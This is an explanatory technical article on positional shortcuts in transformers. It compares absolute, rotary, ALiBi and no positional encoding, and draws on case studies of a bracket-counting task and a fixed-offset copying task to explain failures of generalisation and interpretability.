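# Positional shortcuts in transformers: why solutions tied to absolute positions generalise poorly and are hard to interpret

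## How transformers represent position, and what counts as a positional shortcut

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a sentence or a row of digits, by updating each element with information from the others. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the design in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), and today's large language models build on it. The transformer's central operation, attention, ignores the order of the elements, so designers add information about position separately.

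A network with access to position can base its answers on it. Suppose the relevant item is always ninth in the training sequences. One network might learn to recognise the item, and another to read whatever is in the ninth position. Both score perfectly on these sequences, but the second fails when the item moves. Solutions tied to absolute positions are reputed to break on inputs of a new length or layout and to be hard to interpret. In *Contextual Counting*, Golkar, Bietti and colleagues (2024) had trouble interpreting a small model that performed different computations at different token positions.

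### Attention

The model receives its input as tokens (words, pieces of words, digits, symbols) and turns each one into a vector, the token's embedding. An attention head multiplies the vector at each index by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update the token at index i, the head takes the dot product of i's query with the key of each token j and divides by √d, where d is the number of coordinates in these vectors. The result, called the attention logit, is high when the query and key point the same way. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The head's output at i is the weighted average of the values. If one logit is much larger than the rest, the head in effect copies the value of that token j, and researchers say that token i "attends to" or "reads"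 token j.

A layer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and then a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. Language models usually add a causal mask, which stops each token from attending to later ones. Without a mask or a position signal, shuffling the input tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way, so the network treats a sentence as a bag of words.

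### Four ways of supplying position

A learned absolute position embedding is a vector pᵢ that depends only on the index i. The model adds it to the token's own vector before the first layer, and training adjusts it with the model's other parameters. GPT-3 uses these embeddings, as Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) note in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*. The table of vectors has a fixed number of rows, so positions beyond the last row have no embedding. Vaswani and colleagues also described the sinusoidal encoding, which isn't learned and uses sine and cosine waves to compute a vector for any index.

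*RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced rotary encoding, or RoPE. It splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's index, without adding anything to the embeddings. The dot product of a given query at position n and a given key at position t then depends on position only through the difference t − n, so the two get the same logit at positions 5 and 8 as at 505 and 508. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) calls RoPE the most common strategy for the standard forms of attention. However, encoding relative distance does not guarantee that a model will work on longer inputs. When Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models of about 107 million parameters on ten tasks, the ones with RoPE extrapolated poorly, much like those with sinusoidal absolute embeddings.

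ALiBi, which Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) proposed in *Train Short, Test Long*, subtracts from each attention logit a penalty proportional to the distance between the two tokens. Each head has its own slope, fixed before training, and with eight heads the slopes range from 1/2 to 1/256. Because the penalty grows linearly with distance, the positional part of a single ALiBi head can favour the nearest token but can't single out one further back, such as the token three places back. Han, Chai and Wang (2026) prove this in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*.

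A transformer with no positional encoding (NoPE) still gets some information about order from the causal mask, because the token at position 50 can attend to 50 tokens and the token at position 1 only to itself. If every sequence opens with the same start token and a head spreads its attention evenly, the start token gets weight 1/i at position i, and the feed-forward network can compute i from that weight. Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that the first layer of such a model can recover absolute positions and that later layers can turn them into distances. In practice, the NoPE models they trained had attention patterns closest to those of models with one learned bias per distance. Removing positional encoding therefore does not rule out solutions tied to absolute positions, but the model has to compute the positions before it can use them.

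### The four terms of an attention logit

With absolute embeddings, the vector that enters the first layer at index i is xᵢ + pᵢ, content plus position. Fold the query and key matrices into a single matrix W and leave out the √d. The logit then expands like any product of two sums:

(xᵢ + pᵢ)ᵀ W (xⱼ + pⱼ) = xᵢᵀWxⱼ + xᵢᵀWpⱼ + pᵢᵀWxⱼ + pᵢᵀWpⱼ

*Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training* (Ke, He and Liu, 2020) uses this expansion, and the usual names for its terms appear in *DeBERTa* (2020), which describes a language model built around a similar split. The content-content term scores one token's identity against another's. The content-position term scores the current token's identity against a numbered position, regardless of which token is there. The position-content term scores the current token's position against another token's identity. The position-position term scores pairs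 of positions, regardless of the tokens in them.

A toy example shows how a head can act on one term and ignore the rest. The vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and each token and each index has its own coordinate, so x and p share no coordinates. W therefore splits into four blocks, one for each term. We can set a single entry of W to 5 and all others to 0, then see where the last token of the sequence attends.

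| The one nonzero entry | Rule | A B B | B A B | B A B B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| content-content (B, A) | a B reads any A | place 1 | place 2 | place 2 |
| content-position (B, 1) | a B reads place 1 | place 1 | place 1 | place 1 |
| position-content (3, A) | place 3 reads any A | place 1 | place 2 | all places equally |
| position-position (3, 1) | place 3 reads place 1 | place 1 | place 1 | all places equally |

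On the input A B B, all of these heads produce the logits 5, 0, 0, and softmax puts about 99% of the weight on place 1. We can't tell the heads apart from this input alone. Moving the A splits them into two groups, and adding a fourth token separates the heads that still have a rule at place 4 from those that have none.

In trained networks, content and position share the same coordinates, and the same W has to serve all four terms. Ke and colleagues objected to this sharing. They plotted the terms for the pretrained language model BERT, found the two that mix content and position nearly uniform, and built a variant without them. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, compute a separate matrix for each term of each first-layer head. They then jointly train a set of gates to switch off as many pieces of the model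 as possible while keeping its output close to the original. If the model's answers stay the same when a term is switched off, the head did not need that term.

The expansion is exact only for the first layer, since later layers receive vectors that already mix the content and position of many tokens. Huang and colleagues can extend it to later layers, but the number of terms grows exponentially with depth. The expansion also does not apply directly to RoPE. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) points out that rotation scales every content match by a factor that depends on distance, rather than adding a position term.

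Even when a model adds position embeddings to token embeddings, the exponential in the softmax turns a sum of positional and content terms into a product in the attention weights. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) uses this to write a first-layer head's attention as a positional kernel times a content factor. Some of the kernels it finds give more weight to nearby tokens, some decay slowly with distance, and some are flat.

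### What counts as a shortcut

A positional shortcut is a learned solution that relies on the absolute positions of tokens in the training data, even though the task is defined by content or relative order. Shifting the whole pattern along the sequence leaves the correct answer unchanged but can change the model's answer, because the model depends on position indices in a way that happened to give correct answers throughout training.

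The term "positional shortcut" comes from work such as *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025). In its task, a trigger token appears twice, and the model has to output the token that followed the first trigger. Each training sequence has as many filler tokens before the first trigger as between the answer and the second trigger, so the answer is always at the midpoint. With three fillers in each stretch, for example, the answer is at position 5 and the second trigger at position 9. A model can find the earlier trigger and copy the token after it, which is what an induction head does, or it can copy the token at the midpoint regardless of which tokens appear. Both methods give the right answer on every training example. Only the midpoint rule is a shortcut, because the task defines the answer by the trigger before it.

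Whether a solution counts as a shortcut depends on the task, so we can't identify one by looking at a head alone. The content-position head in the table, which always reads place 1, would be correct if the task were to return the first token. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) reports that its positional models do this task with 100% accuracy at ten times the training length. Other tasks also require an index, such as finding the fifth item of a list or, in an example from Li's *Theoretical Analysis of Positional Encodings in Transformer Models* (2025), deciding whether a token falls in the first quarter of the sequence.

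Han and colleagues found a case where RoPE, a relative encoding, generalises worse than absolute embeddings. They fitted the positional part of a single attention head at length 20 and checked how many positions beyond that length still read the first token. With absolute embeddings, where each later position reuses the last trained vector, all of them did. With RoPE, the share fell from 80% at length 30 to 12% at length 128 and 4% at length 512.

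Attending to the previous token is another legitimate use of position, because the task is defined by relative order. A head that does this at every position is translation invariant, meaning that it computes the same thing wherever the pattern appears. With absolute embeddings, such a head has to combine many separate preferences (position 2 attends to position 1, position 3 to position 2, and so on), but it may still behave as a single rule across all the positions that training covered.

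Contextual position, a term from Golkar and colleagues, means a place defined by the input's own structure, such as "inside the third bracketed region". Adding ten zeros to the front of a sequence raises the index of every original token by ten, but the third region is still the third. A model that works out the region from the brackets is using content, even though the result is a kind of location.

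### Two failures that look alike

A model with absolute embeddings may fail on long inputs because the embeddings for some positions were never trained. If training sequences have at most 40 tokens, the embedding for position 41, p₄₁, is never used, so the loss never updates it. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (Singh, Mishra and Raut, 2026) proves that such vectors carry no information about the task. An attention head may have learned a sensible rule and still receive noise at position 41.

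The other cause is a rule tied to trained indices. In one form, which Singh and colleagues call position pinning, the head favours a fixed place inside the training range even when the target moves. Such a rule can fail even at indices whose embeddings are fully trained. For example, the trigger task could have one filler before the first trigger and five between the two triggers. The second trigger is then at place 9, as it was in training, but the answer is now at place 3. The midpoint rule wrongly copies from place 5.

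Experiments on longer inputs often cannot distinguish a positional shortcut from a failure caused by untrained position embeddings. In *Rational Transductors* (2026), a two-layer transformer with learned position embeddings was trained only on sequences of length 40, and its accuracy fell to chance, about 20%, on longer ones. The paper describes this as overfitting to the training positions. But every position vector after the fortieth still had its random starting value, which could cause the collapse by itself, so we can't tell from this result what rule the model had learned.

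Missing vectors cannot be the whole explanation of why absolute schemes extrapolate badly, because sinusoidal encodings supply a well-defined vector at every index and still fail. Press and colleagues trained a sinusoidal language model on 512 tokens at a time. Its predictions improved with up to 20 extra tokens, held steady to about 50, and then got worse. In the single-head setting of Han and colleagues, the sinusoidal head fitted to read the previous token at length 20 picks the right token at only 45% of the new positions at length 60, and 34% at length 128. Han and colleagues also prove that weights which would work at every length exist, but fitting at the training length does not find them.

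The remedies also differ. Training with indices drawn at random from a larger range gives every embedding some training, and Singh and colleagues credit this method with removing the untrained-index failure. But random indices also break up any fixed layout, so if the method works, that doesn't show which failure the model had.

### Tests that expose a shortcut

The most common test for a positional shortcut is to change the input length. With learned absolute embeddings, shorter inputs are more informative than longer ones because they use only trained embeddings, so untrained embeddings cannot explain a drop in accuracy. Golkar and colleagues trained at length 512 and tested at 300 partly for this reason. The drop need not come from a positional shortcut, since some of their models had no positional encoding and still failed at the new length. Those models had come to use the number of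 0-tokens, which was roughly constant in training, as a fixed reference quantity. Longer inputs also make softmax spread its weight over more tokens, which can reduce accuracy even when a head favours the right ones.

Shifting the whole input is a more specific test. The experimenter moves neutral filler from the end of the sequence to the front, which changes the index of every relevant token without changing the sequence length or the distances between those tokens. A simpler version keeps the same input but numbers positions from 100 instead of 1. This version is informative only for absolute embeddings, because RoPE and ALiBi depend on differences between indices and NoPE has no indices to change.

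The most direct test for a positional shortcut, as defined here, is to move the relevant tokens relative to each other while keeping the content the same. Kawata and colleagues do this when they test with unequal stretches of filler. Total length, vocabulary and indices can all stay within the range covered in training, so a solution that finds the trigger by its identity should pass and the midpoint rule must fail. This test also catches rules based on distance, such as "copy from four places back", which a shift of the whole input can miss if that distance was fixed in training.

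All of these methods use only the model's inputs and outputs, so they show that the answer depends on position but not how. To study the mechanism, researchers can intervene on the activations. An interchange test copies activations from the model's run on one input into its run on another and checks whether the answer follows the position or the item. A knockout test blocks attention between chosen tokens. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) uses both to distinguish a positional mechanism for linking items to their attributes from a symbolic one. Its text-only models learned the positional mechanism from all four random starting points, though the layer where it took effect varied. The activations at tokens naming an item carried clear information about the item's position but almost none about its attribute.

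## Counting ones between brackets: a model that gives each position its own job

Golkar and colleagues trained small transformers on a counting task whose answer does not depend on absolute position, and studied how the models solved it. They could explain their best model with a short formula. Their best model with absolute position embeddings was much less accurate, and they could not say what algorithm it ran.

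### The task and the models

The input is a string of 0s and 1s in which square brackets mark off regions that do not overlap. The model has to report how many 1s each region contains. A short example with three regions is

`1 [ 1 0 1 ] 0 1 [ 0 1 ] 1 [ 1 1 0 1 ]`

and the answer is 2, 1, 3. The other three 1s stand outside the brackets and don't count. Golkar and colleagues wanted a miniature of scientific problems such as counting the receptors inside one neuron, where a system has to find an object's borders before it can measure anything inside them. Every training input had 512 tokens and four regions.

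Each model has an encoder, which reads the sequence, and a decoder, which produces the counts. Each consists of one transformer block with one attention head. The decoder receives four prompt tokens, one per region. Each prompt token attends to the encoder's output and yields a probability for every possible count. To make the models easier to interpret, Golkar and colleagues reduced the decoder to this attention step and the linear layers after it. The output is therefore a weighted sum of value vectors, passed through a linear map and a softmax.

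They compared learned absolute embeddings, RoPE, ALiBi and NoPE, with and without a causal mask, and trained three models with different random seeds for each configuration. They scored the four regions separately because a model can learn some and miss others. One model predicted three of the counts correctly and failed on the fourth. Each configuration has twelve scores, but they come from only three networks, so the effective sample size is closer to three than to twelve.

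The best models gave the right count the highest probability nearly 100% of the time, and the right count was always among their five most probable answers. NoPE produced the most accurate model, but its results varied most between runs, and many runs never reached a good solution. RoPE came close to the best NoPE accuracy and reached a good solution much more often. The best models with absolute embeddings were considerably worse than the best NoPE models. ALiBi also did poorly, and models without a causal mask hardly learned the task.

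### How the best model labels the regions

The most accurate model has a causal mask, a start token and no positional encoding. Its one-layer encoder receives only token identities, so each attention logit depends only on the identities of the two tokens, and a small table of token pairs describes the whole attention pattern. The 1s attend only to brackets, so the attention output at each 1 is the average of the value vectors of the brackets before it.

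This average tells the model which region the 1 is in. Let u be the value vector of an opening bracket and w that of a closing bracket. After p opening and q closing brackets, the average is

(p·u + q·w) / (p + q).

Inside region k there have been k opening brackets and k − 1 closing ones, so the share of u is k/(2k − 1). Between regions the two numbers are equal, so the share is always one half.

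| Where the 1 stands | Opening brackets so far | Closing brackets so far | Share of u | Share of w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Region 2 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Region 3 | 3 | 2 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| Region 4 | 4 | 3 | 4/7 | 3/7 |
| Any gap after a region | equal | equal | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the example above, the 1 in the second region comes after two opening brackets and one closing bracket, so it reads two thirds of u and one third of w. The mixture depends on the brackets rather than on the token's index, so the model has computed a contextual position.

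Golkar and colleagues checked this against the model's activations. The 1s attend to only two kinds of vector, so their attention outputs can be shown in a two-dimensional plot. In the plot, the 1s separate by region, and the 1s in the gaps between regions all fall on the same point.

The labels also explain why the causal mask matters. Without it, every 1 would average over all eight brackets, four of each kind, so the share would be one half everywhere. A model without a mask could in principle use absolute embeddings to tell earlier brackets from later ones. But Golkar and colleagues prove that its vectors would need at least as many coordinates as the sequence has tokens to imitate the mask exactly.

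The labelling step adapts the construction Kazemnejad and colleagues used to prove that NoPE models can recover absolute position from the attention weight on the start token. In their proof, every token has a 1 in one coordinate, and the key matrix uses only that coordinate, so all keys are equal and attention is spread evenly. The value matrix uses only a second coordinate, which marks the start token.

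A later layer turns the recovered indices into distances. Its query at position t contains (1, −t) and its key at position i contains (i, 1), so their dot product is i − t. The bracket circuit uses the same averaging but only over brackets, so the result depends on the number of brackets so far, not the number of tokens.

Golkar and colleagues prove that one causal layer can label any number of regions this way. But successive labels get closer together, because the shares for regions k and k + 1 differ by 1/(4k² − 1). The difference is 1/3 between the first and second regions, 1/15 between the second and third, and 1/399 between the tenth and eleventh. With four regions, the smallest difference is 1/35.

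### From region to count

The labels lie on a line between u and w, and a dot product along that line can favour only one of its ends. To single out region 2 or region 3, the model has to move the labels off the line, which the encoder's feed-forward network can do. The keys in the trained decoder are consistent with this. The 1s of different regions are spread apart, and all of them are separate from the 1s in the gaps. The prompt token for region 3 can then attend almost only to the 1s of region 3 and the start token.

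The start token makes counting possible. If the prompt token attended only to the 1s, its attention weights would still sum to one, and the average of three identical vectors is the same as the average of thirty. Suppose the prompt token also attends to the start token, with the same logit as for each 1. If the region contains n ones, they together receive n/(n + 1) of the attention and the start token receives 1/(n + 1), so the ratio of the two shares is n.

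Golkar and colleagues write the model's output as

softmax(n·a(1)·v(1) + a(start)·v(start)),

where a(1) and a(start) are the attention weights on a single 1 and on the start token, and v(1) and v(start) are their value vectors after the remaining linear layers. Each of these vectors has one entry for every possible count. One rises as the count increases and the other falls, and their weighted sum peaks near n. For several values of n, the distribution from this formula closely matches the one the model produces.

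The model's predictions get less sharp as the count grows, a weakness that also fits the formula. With equal logits, going from two 1s to three raises their total attention share from 0.667 to 0.750, while going from 20 to 21 raises it only from 0.952 to 0.955. Other logits would change these numbers, but the differences would still shrink at large counts.

Simplifying the decoder made this analysis possible, but the circuit might depend on that simplification. Golkar and colleagues also trained models whose decoder had a feed-forward network. In most of the successful ones, the 1s again attended to earlier brackets, and the decoder attended to the 1s of the relevant region. The model they show used closing brackets as its fixed competitor and ignored the start token.

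### The best model with absolute embeddings

Part of this circuit also appears in the best model with absolute embeddings. Golkar and colleagues plotted its encoder attention in two parts, one from token identity and one from position. The 1s still attend mainly to brackets in the identity part, but the position part strongly favours certain indices, although nothing in the task makes any index special.

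The decoder's attention also depends on position. Golkar and colleagues report that tokens at specific positions carry out different computations, which makes the algorithm harder to work out. They call the result an ad hoc solution that estimates the number of 1s, and they give no formula for it. Their plots may not show the whole pattern, because they leave out the two terms of the attention logit that mix content with position.

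Attention plots for one trained model, with no measure of difficulty, are thin evidence that absolute embeddings make models hard to interpret. Golkar and colleagues could have tested how closely a short formula predicts the model's output, as they did for NoPE. They could also have switched off the positional part of the attention to see which answers changed. Without such a test, we can't rule out that some of the favoured indices have little effect on the counts.

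The comparison is also uneven, because the NoPE model solves the task almost perfectly and the absolute model does not. A network that gets only approximate answers may have no short description, whatever position signal it receives. Separating the effect of accuracy from that of the position signal would require comparing an absolute model and a NoPE model that are equally accurate.

The absolute model relied on position in a task defined by content, but it did badly even on new inputs of the training length. So it also doesn't fit the usual picture of a positional shortcut, which gives correct answers in training and fails when the layout changes.

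### Why the more expressive model does worse

A transformer with absolute embeddings can compute everything the same transformer can compute without them, because setting all its position vectors to zero makes the two networks identical. The absolute models could therefore have learned the circuit that solved the task, but training did not produce it. Golkar and colleagues conclude that these models have difficulty ignoring the position signal, but they did not test why. The task suggests two possible reasons.

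First, the region labels need very even attention. A 1 in the second region should give equal weight to the three brackets before it, which makes the share of u 2/3. Suppose the closing bracket is at an index that adds 0.29 to its logit. Its weight relative to the others rises from 1 to about 1.33, and the share of u drops to 2/3.33, or 0.6, which is the label for region 3. Brackets can appear almost anywhere among the 512 positions, so the model needs nearly equal preferences across all of them. Position vectors usually start at random values, so these preferences are uneven at first and training has to flatten them, which isn't necessary in a NoPE model because it has no such preferences.

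The other possible reason is that position gives a rough clue to the answer. The regions come in order, so an early token is more likely to be in region 1 than in region 4. Suppose the eight brackets fall uniformly at random. A token at index 85, one sixth of the way along, then has a 37% chance of being in region 1, a 10% chance of being in region 2 and less than a 1% chance of being in region 3 or 4. A decoder that estimated region 1's count from the early tokens would do better than chance without using the brackets. Early in training, this could reduce the loss before the bracket circuit works, and the resulting preferences for certain indices would then distort the circuit's averages. This explanation would also fit the description of the absolute models as estimating the number of 1s.

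Clues of this kind are common in counting tasks, and experimenters sometimes try to remove them. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes tasks in which a model sees a series of objects and must then reproduce their number. If every token before the signal to respond is an object, the signal's position reveals the count. The study therefore includes versions in which each of these tokens has a 20% chance of being filler that the model should ignore.

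### Why RoPE models learn the NoPE circuit

RoPE also brings position into every attention logit, but the best RoPE models learned the same circuit as the best NoPE model. This was possible because RoPE rotates different pairs of coordinates at different speeds. With the usual settings and a head of 64 coordinates, the fastest pair turns by about 57 degrees per token, while the slowest turns by about 4 degrees over 512 tokens. A query and key that point the same way in the slowest pair therefore match almost equally well at any distance within such a sequence.

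Golkar and colleagues split the encoder attention of their best RoPE model by rotation speed and found that most of it came from the slowest-rotating pairs of dimensions. A bracket 400 tokens back therefore counts about as much as one 10 tokens back, as the region labels require. RoPE provides dimensions in which position has almost no effect from the start, whereas a model with absolute embeddings has to learn to ignore position.

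ALiBi has no such coordinates, because its distance penalty applies to the whole logit. Since the models have only one head, Golkar and colleagues tried several fixed slopes between 1 and 0.01. With steep slopes, the model attended only to nearby tokens and did no better than chance. Accuracy improved as the slope got smaller and the model became more like NoPE. In standard ALiBi, even a slope of 0.01 lowers a bracket's logit by 1 for every 100 tokens of distance, so a bracket 100 tokens further back gets only 37% of the weight of a nearer one. This distorts the average that the circuit depends on.

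The finding about slow rotations comes from analysing one trained model. In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of rotation speed more directly by setting it themselves. They trained one-head models with a single speed on two tasks. The index task was to return the symbol at a given index, and the retrieval task was to find a symbol by its identity and return the number attached to it. Models with slow rotations failed on the index task, and models with fast rotations failed on the retrieval task.

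Urrutia and colleagues also formally define the two kinds of attention. A head acts symbolically on an input if each key keeps its logit when it moves to another position. It acts positionally if each position keeps its logit when a different key stands there. They prove that a head can do both only if it gives all earlier tokens the same logit. A NoPE head always acts symbolically. In the model with absolute embeddings, the encoder head attends more to brackets and to certain indices, so it fits neither definition.

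It is less clear why training finds the circuit more often with RoPE than with NoPE, since the circuit doesn't use position. Golkar and colleagues leave this open, but other experiments also suggest that RoPE makes training easier. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) describes a transformer variant trained to track a series of swaps. Without RoPE, it learned more slowly, and its accuracy stayed at chance when it was trained on 256 swaps from the start. When training started at 32 swaps and the number doubled each time accuracy reached 99%, the version without RoPE got to 100% and lost less accuracy at each doubling than the version with RoPE.

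*Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) finds that NoPE language models predict text less well than RoPE models throughout training. Its explanation is that RoPE heads receive stronger gradients towards position-dependent attention patterns at the start of training, which could speed up learning in language, where word order matters. This doesn't explain why RoPE would help a model find a circuit that ignores position.

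Slow rotations only approximate the NoPE circuit, and the approximation gets worse with length. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) points out that even the slowest pairs drift out of alignment if the context is long enough. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) describes how longer contexts make it harder for RoPE to keep preferences between tokens stable while still telling neighbouring positions apart. At 512 tokens the drift is too small to matter here.

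### Shorter inputs and fewer regions

Golkar and colleagues tested the trained models on two kinds of new input: sequences of 300 tokens with four regions, and sequences with three regions. Some models stayed accurate and others fell to chance. Only a few of the models that had done well in training also did well on the shorter sequences. With three regions, RoPE models generalised much better than NoPE models.

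Some failures were not positional. The decoder needs a fixed competitor for the 1s, and any token that appears equally often in every training sequence can fill that role. The start token is a safe choice because every sequence has exactly one. But every training sequence also had exactly four closing brackets, and about half of its tokens were 0s, and some models used the brackets or the 0s instead.

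| Token used as the constant | 300 tokens, four regions | Three regions |
|---|---|---|
| Start token | works | works |
| Closing bracket | works | fails |
| 0 | fails | works |

A model that uses closing brackets in effect measures the ratio of 1s to closing brackets, of which there were four in training. In a sequence with only three regions, nine 1s produce the same ratio as twelve did in training, so the model should overestimate the count. A model that uses 0s has the same problem when the sequence length changes. A sequence of 512 tokens contains about 250 zeros and one of 300 tokens about 145, so nine 1s in the shorter sequence produce the same ratio as about fifteen in the longer one.

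The most accurate NoPE model without a start token was of the closing-bracket type. It labelled the 1s by region just as the best model did, and its closing brackets had almost the same value vectors as the best model's start token. Because Golkar and colleagues knew which token served as the constant, they could explain why the closing-bracket model handled shorter sequences but failed with three regions. This explanation supports their reading of the NoPE circuits better than the attention plots alone do.

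Because of such constants, a failure at length 300 does not prove a positional shortcut. If a model with absolute embeddings failed the test, the cause could be its use of positions, the constant it uses, or both. One could check by keeping the length at 512 and changing the proportion of 0s. A model that uses 0s as its constant should then fail even though every index appeared in training.

We also learn little from these tests about how well absolute embeddings generalise. The absolute models were already much less accurate at the training length, so their accuracy had less room to fall on new inputs. On this task, the evidence against absolute embeddings is their lower accuracy at the training length.

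### Later tests on related tasks

Chang and Bisk (2025), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, studied a similar problem with somewhat larger models of one, two or four layers. In their selective counting task, a sequence mixes ten kinds of token, and at each token the model must output how many of that kind have appeared so far. As with the brackets, the answer depends on which tokens have appeared, not on their indices. The test sequences were longer than those in training, but no count exceeded ten, the highest count in training.

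They also started numbering positions at a random integer in each training sequence, so that every position embedding was trained. The table gives the percentage of correct answers beyond the training length, for the best of five runs.

| Layers | Start token | NoPE | Learned absolute | RoPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 9.3 | 10.6 | 29.9 |
| 1 | yes | 99.5 | 99.4 | 68.2 |
| 2 | no | 94.1 | 13.9 | 49.1 |
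| 2 | yes | 99.9 | 95.8 | 40.9 |
| 4 | no | 100 | 100 | 52.5 |

As in the bracket task, the two-layer models without a start token generalise with NoPE but not with absolute embeddings. Chang and Bisk argue that the model needs the first token as a fixed reference for counting. A NoPE model can identify the first token through the causal mask, because that token can attend only to itself. A model with absolute embeddings may use position to find the first token, but it then has to ignore position when it compares token identities. Adding a start token removes the need to search, and the gap between NoPE and absolute embeddings almost disappears.

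So absolute embeddings do not always prevent a content-based solution. Chang and Bisk confirmed this inside the one-layer models trained with a start token. For each pair of token types, they measured how much the attention logit varied with the positions of the two tokens. The logit varied least with learned absolute embeddings and most with RoPE.

This is the reverse of what Golkar and colleagues found, where RoPE models learned to ignore position and absolute models did not. The random numbering may explain part of the difference. When numbering can start anywhere, a token's index no longer shows how far along the sequence it is, so the kind of clue described for the bracket task disappears. Golkar and colleagues don't report shifting positions this way. But the two studies also differ in task, number of heads and model size, and Chang and Bisk report the best point in training as well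 as the best run. We can't tell which difference matters without changing one at a time, and nobody has reported training the bracket models with randomly shifted positions.

Chang and Bisk also give an example in which absolute embeddings produced a solution that was general and easy to interpret. The input consists of identical tokens, and at each one the model has to give the number of tokens so far, modulo 10. Without a start token, NoPE and RoPE models scored about 12% even at the training length, because all the value vectors are the same and so their weighted average is the same at every position, whatever the weights. Two-layer models with absolute embeddings reached 100% on longer sequences.

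Chang and Bisk could also describe how these models did it. The model finds the first token and takes the difference between its index and the current token's, modulo 10. Consistent with this, the internal vectors form ten clusters, one for each remainder, so positions 1, 11 and 21 fall into the same cluster. The model uses absolute indices throughout, but applies the same rule to all of them.

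## Reading a token a fixed distance back: why absolute embeddings fail at the first unseen length

On the bracket task, models with absolute embeddings were already inaccurate at the training length. Singh and colleagues chose a much simpler task, which models with the same kind of embedding solve perfectly at the training lengths but fail at longer ones. The task and the model are small enough to trace this failure to its cause.

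### The task and the result

The input is a sequence of random tokens from a vocabulary of 20, and the model has to output the token K places before the last one. With K = 3 and the input

`D B A F C B E A`

the last token is at position 8, so the answer is C, at position 5. Because the tokens are random, their identities give no hint about which one to copy. The model has one layer and one attention head with 64 coordinates, and no feed-forward network. It makes one prediction per sequence, from the last token. Singh and colleagues trained it on lengths 8 to 16 and tested it on lengths up to 48. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.05.

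With K = 1, the RoPE model's accuracy fell slowly, from 1.00 at length 12 to 0.83 at length 48. The model with learned absolute embeddings scored 1.00 at the training lengths and about 0.07 at every longer one. These are averages over eight random seeds, and the same gap appeared with K = 2 and K = 3.

Han and colleagues independently got a similar result. They trained one-head models on up to 20 tokens and tested them at length 60. When the task was to read the previous token, models with RoPE scored 87% and models with learned absolute embeddings scored 8%, which is chance for their vocabulary of 12. When the task was to return the first token, the absolute models scored 100% at length 60. The absolute models therefore failed when the target moved with the end of the sequence, not on longer sequences in general.

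### Why the learned rule carries over with RoPE

To see why a RoPE logit depends only on distance, picture each of the head's 32 coordinate pairs as an arrow in a plane. Suppose that, before rotation, the query's arrow has length a and angle φ, and the key's arrow has length b and angle ψ. Rotation adds nθ to the angle of a query at position n and tθ to that of a key at position t, where θ is the pair's rotation speed. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, so the pair contributes

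ab · cos(ψ − φ + (t − n)θ).

Each contribution depends on the positions only through the difference t − n. The logit is the sum of 32 such contributions divided by a constant, so it also depends on position only through t − n.

This proof takes the vectors before rotation as given. In a one-layer model these vectors depend only on the tokens, but in deeper models they can also contain positional information from earlier layers. This is one way traces of absolute position can arise in RoPE language models.

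The proof also doesn't show which distance gets the highest logit. Training covered distances up to 15, and a sequence of 48 tokens has distances up to 47, so one of the new distances could get a higher logit than the target. Singh and colleagues found, however, that average attention peaked exactly K places back in every run and at every length.

For K = 2 and K = 3, they traced this peak to a direction that the queries and keys share. The average query points roughly where the average key would point after K steps of backward rotation, so all 32 cosines are close to their maximum at distance K. At other distances they no longer peak together, because the pairs rotate at different speeds. If all pairs had equal weight, no distance four or more places from the target would score above 75% of the peak.

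A model whose scores depend only on distance can still fail at unseen lengths. When Singh and colleagues replaced softmax with raw, unnormalised scores, the RoPE model's accuracy with K = 2 fell from 0.96 at length 16 to 0.07 at length 48. Its scores still depended only on distance, but training fixed them at just 16 distances, and a head with 32 rotation speeds can fit those 16 values and take almost any value at other distances. With softmax, the same head scored 1.00 at length 48, while a head with only 16 coordinates scored 0.41.

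### Why nothing marks the target with absolute embeddings

With learned absolute embeddings, only the vectors for positions 1 to 16 receive a gradient from this task. Later vectors keep their random starting values, or shrink towards zero at every step if training uses weight decay.

With K = 3 and a test length of 24, the last token is at position 24 and the answer is at position 21. The table compares the four terms of the target's logit at this length with those at length 16, where the answer is at position 13.

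| Term | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|
| content-content | compares two random tokens | compares two random tokens |
| content-position | can favour place 13, but at every length alike | p₂₁ is untrained |
| position-content | favours certain tokens, wherever they stand | p₂₄ is untrained |
| position-position | can link place 16 to place 13 | p₂₄ and p₂₁ are both untrained |

Only the position-position term can follow a target that moves with the end of the sequence, and at length 24 neither of its vectors has been trained. Positions 17 to 23 are all untrained, so the model hasn't learned to distinguish position 21 from position 18 or 22.

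The trained vectors at this length belong to positions 1 to 16, none of which contains the answer. Position pinning arises because any stable preference the head has must be for one of these positions. With K = 2 and strong weight decay, the favoured position was close to 14, where the answer is in the longest training sequences. Without weight decay, it was around 8 and varied more between runs. Accuracy was 0.08 to 0.10 in either case, so the failure doesn't depend on which position the head favours.

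The formal argument applies only when both the last token and the answer are outside the trained range, which means at lengths above 16 + K. With K = 3, the answer is still at a trained position at lengths 17 to 19, but the last token's position embedding is untrained, and the head uses that embedding to find the position three places back. So we should expect the failure to start at length 17, although the shortest new length in the experiment was 20.

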